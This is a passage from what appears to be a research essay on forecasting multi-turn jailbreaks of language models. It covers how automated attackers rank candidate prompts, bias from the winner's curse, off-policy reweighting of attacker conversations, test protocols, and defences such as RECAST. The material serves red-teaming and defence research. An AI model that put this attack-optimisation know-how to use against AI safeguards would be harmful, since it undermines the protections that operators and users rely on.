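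Searching over more candidates makes the exaggeration larger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that $\kappa_K$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. $\kappa_K$ is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000, so if all the candidates had the same true value, the highest estimate would be 0.25 or 0.32 too high.

With normal errors of equal size, searching more candidates doesn't make the chosen prompt worse. But it can if the estimator is badly wrong about a few unusual prompts. Suppose 99% of prompts have a value of 0.3 and the estimator scores them correctly. The other 1% have a value of 0.1, but the estimator scores them at 0.6. The auditor will choose one of these whenever the search finds one.

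| Prompts searched | Chance of choosing an overrated prompt | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.10 |

The estimator's average squared error over all prompts is only 0.0025, so an ordinary accuracy test would make it look excellent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar point using an example model that is accurate and calibrated on historical data. The option with the best predicted outcome actually yields zero, because choosing the best prediction leads to a region where the model is much less accurate. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Gao et al. (2022) measured how choosing among more candidates increasingly over-optimises a reward model, a learned substitute for human ratings.

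Pessimism, or lowering a candidate's score when its estimate is uncertain, is a partial remedy. It would help with the overrated prompts only if the estimator could detect that they were unusual. Running new playouts from the chosen prompt is a safer check.

A better ranking also helps an attacker less if they can send every candidate prompt. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the judge that ranked its prompts. Better judges raised the success rate of the top-ranked prompt, but made almost no difference to how often at least one of the 25 prompts succeeded.

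### Reusing another attacker's conversations

Collecting new conversations for every attacker takes a lot of computing power, so it would be convenient to reuse old ones. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value under one policy from data that another policy produced. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to conversations that the new attacker would be more likely to have. If $\pi_b$ is the old attacker and $\pi_e$ the new one, a conversation with $H$ prompts has the weight

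$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(u_t\mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_b(u_t\mid s_{t-1})}$$

The average of $w$ times the outcome is then an unbiased estimate. The probabilities of the target's replies cancel out, but only if the target is the same in both cases.

Reweighting old data can estimate a new attacker's success rate only if the old attacker sometimes sent every kind of prompt that the new one sends. Suppose that in half of its conversations, the new attacker uses a tactic that the old attacker never tried. If the other half succeed 10% of the time, the new attacker's overall success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, and no weighting of the old data can narrow that range.

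Even with full coverage, the weights can vary widely. Suppose there are two kinds of prompts. The old attacker picks them equally often, while the new one picks the first kind 90% of the time. Each prompt of the first kind multiplies a conversation's weight by 1.8, and each prompt of the second kind multiplies it by 0.2. After six turns, the largest weight is about 34, and 1,000 old conversations are worth only about 51 new ones by a standard approximation. After twelve turns, they are worth fewer than three.

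Real attackers choose the exact words of a prompt as well as its kind. If the attacker is a language model, each token adds a factor to the weight, so six prompts of 20 tokens give 120 factors. Small differences in style between two models can then make the weights useless. For a human attacker, the probabilities needed to compute the weights aren't available.

In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) called this problem the curse of horizon because the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) had proved that the squared error grows at least as fast as $2^H$ in the worst case. They list dialogue systems among the affected applications. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilize the estimate,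 can still require about $2^H$ conversations.

To remedy this, Liu, Tang and colleagues propose weighting individual states by how often each policy visits them, instead of weighting whole sequences. This works well when different paths lead to the same state. In a conversation, the state contains the whole transcript, so only one path leads to it, and the ratio of visits is the same product of prompt ratios as before. The method would help only if the estimator grouped similar transcripts together, which introduces errors when those transcripts differ in ways that matter.

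*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that when the number of steps is limited, as in a conversation with a turn limit, weighting states, or weighting each reward only by the steps before it, doesn't always reduce the estimate's variance.

Guo and colleagues show that shared routines can help. If two attackers use the same model to write prompts and differ only in which strategy they give it, only the choices of strategy affect the weight. If they choose a strategy every three turns, the weight for a twelve-turn conversation has four factors instead of twelve. With the same ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, 1,000 old conversations would be about as informative as 138 new ones.

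Training on another model's conversations without importance weights, as Jao and Lampinen did with their transferred probes, avoids the variance those weights add, but the estimates then apply to the other model's jailbreak risk.

### A direct test

A direct test would run the attacker many times from the same unfinished conversation and compare the results with forecasts made beforehand. The researchers first have to decide which replies count as jailbreaks, which harmful goals to sample and what the attacker may do, the three parts of a threat model according to Chouldechova and colleagues. They can then proceed as follows:

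1. Run conversations between several attackers and targets, and save the full state at each turn, including the attacker's private plan.
2. At each saved state, collect several candidate prompts.
3. Record every method's forecast for each candidate before the target replies.
4. Send each candidate many times, continue each conversation to a jailbreak or the turn limit, and have a judge that played no part in training score the results.
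5. Compare the forecasts with the observed jailbreak rates.

Saving 50 conversations at each of six turns gives up to 300 states. With four candidates per state and 100 continuations per candidate, the test needs up to 120,000 continuations. If they all run to the six-turn limit, they average 3.5 target replies each, for a total of up to 420,000 replies for one pair of attacker and target.

Many of those continuations may provide little information. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) restarted an agent that repairs computer networks from 102 recorded states. The agent never succeeded from 85 of them and always succeeded from 16. Estimating the value of every action in just 30 runs would have taken about 6,000 GPU-hours.

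Researchers could run a pilot with a few continuations per prompt, then study the prompts with mixed results more closely. They should leave the pilot results out of the final estimates, because reusing the results that determined which prompts were chosen would bias the estimates. They should also include a random sample of the other prompts and give them more weight, so that the test still represents all the prompts.

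The pilot needs more than a couple of continuations per prompt. On school-level maths problems, *ForkGRPO* (2026) compared small samples with the average of 32 continuations. The mean error was 0.29 with two continuations, 0.22 with four, 0.07 with eight and 0.06 with sixteen. Going from four to eight continuations should cut the error by only about a third, so the larger drop in this paper may not occur elsewhere.

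### Scoring ranking and calibration

Let $f$ be a forecast and $\hat q$ the share of $n$ continuations that end in a jailbreak. The squared difference between them is too large on average because $\hat q$ varies by chance. Subtracting an estimate of that variation gives the forecast's own squared error:

$$(f-\hat q)^2-\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n-1}$$

For a forecast of 0.5 and 40 jailbreaks in 100 continuations, this is $0.01-0.24/99\approx0.0076$.

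One continuation from each of many conversations would be enough to compare the average accuracy of two methods, since chance adds the same amount to both errors on average. Finding out which candidate is best at a given state requires repeated continuations. The researchers should use half of them to identify the best candidate and the other half to estimate its value. Otherwise the test itself would tend to overestimate that value because of the winner's curse.

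A method can rank well and still give poor probabilities. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) tested forecasts of changes in a speaker's emotion. The method that ranked best had an AUC of 0.748, but its calibration error (the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.224, compared with 0.052 for a simpler method that ranked less well. The paper recommends using separate data that resemble actual use to correct the probabilities.

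The test should also show how accuracy changes with the number of turns left before the outcome. Suppose a method forecasts 0.4 for 1,000 conversations, and 400 of them end in a jailbreak. The forecast is correct, but it would seem far too low if the researchers looked only at those 400. They should therefore measure calibration on all conversations that reach a given turn, with separate forecasts for a jailbreak within the next one, two or three turns. To test ranking, they can compare conversations two turns from a jailbreak with others at the same turn that don't have one in the next two turns, and do the same for other distances.

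Researchers should test transfer on attackers, targets and harm categories that were kept entirely out of training. They should report results for each kind of change separately, and then for all of them together. A single average could hide the fact that a method works well on new harm categories but fails on new attackers.

A useful value function should do better than four simpler alternatives:

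- The base rate by turn is the share of conversations reaching that turn that later end in a jailbreak. A method that can't beat it has gained nothing from reading the text.
- A detector, such as the per-turn scorer in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, shows how much of the forecast comes from recognising what is already in the conversation.
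- A prompted forecaster, like Claude Opus 4.8 in the beam search, shows whether it is necessary to train a special model at all.
- Playouts with the same computing budget show whether training was a better use of that budget than simulation.

How the value function compares with playouts depends on how often it will be used. Training on 10,000 six-turn conversations takes 60,000 target replies. That is 60 replies per forecast if the value function makes 1,000 forecasts, enough for ten six-turn playouts each, but less than one reply per forecast if it makes 100,000. In the tests with new attackers, the playouts must also use an attacker from the training set, because using the new attacker would give them information that the value function lacks.

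### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have run this whole test on multi-turn jailbreaks. Kazemnejad and colleagues did much of it in mathematics, where there is no attacker who might change. They compared a critic's estimates with the results of 256 continuations from each state. *TPPO* (2026) makes a similar comparison at fixed points in a maths solution.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on jailbreaks. After each exchange, its system, RECAST, estimates the probability that the first harmful reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. RECAST warned of 88.3% of harmful outcomes, an average of 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations.

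RECAST's forecasts were less accurate over more turns. Its average log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, rose from 0.18 for one turn to 0.64 for five. Part of the rise comes from the larger number of possible outcomes, since giving them all equal probability would produce a log loss of 0.69 for one turn and 1.79 for five.

Lin, Qian and colleagues also tested RECAST on two attack methods that they had kept out of training. It reduced the success rate of the familiar attacks from 62.2% to 36.6%, and that of the new ones from 80.8% to 55.3%. The relative reduction was smaller for the new attacks (31.6%, compared with 41.2%), but both rates fell by about 26 percentage points.

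RECAST, which forecasts attacks, stopped about as many as THRD, the training-free defence that recognises them by adding up warning signs. The average success rate across all the attacks and targets was 45.9% with RECAST and 45.7% with THRD. The rate fell to 40.4% when RECAST was combined with a separate filter for harmful replies.

The data also make it hard to tell how much RECAST really predicts. Another language model made the harmless conversations by rewriting harmful ones, so RECAST may have learned to recognize signs of the rewriting. Models also inserted extra exchanges to lengthen conversations, so some of the replies RECAST read didn't come from the target.

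Each conversation has only one recorded outcome, so we can't tell from the data which of several next prompts was most likely to lead to a jailbreak. Lin, Qian and colleagues compare RECAST's forecasts with those of other trained networks, but they don't compare them with the base rate by turn or with playouts, and they don't report calibration. RECAST also reads the target's reply before it makes a forecast, so it estimates V, not Q.
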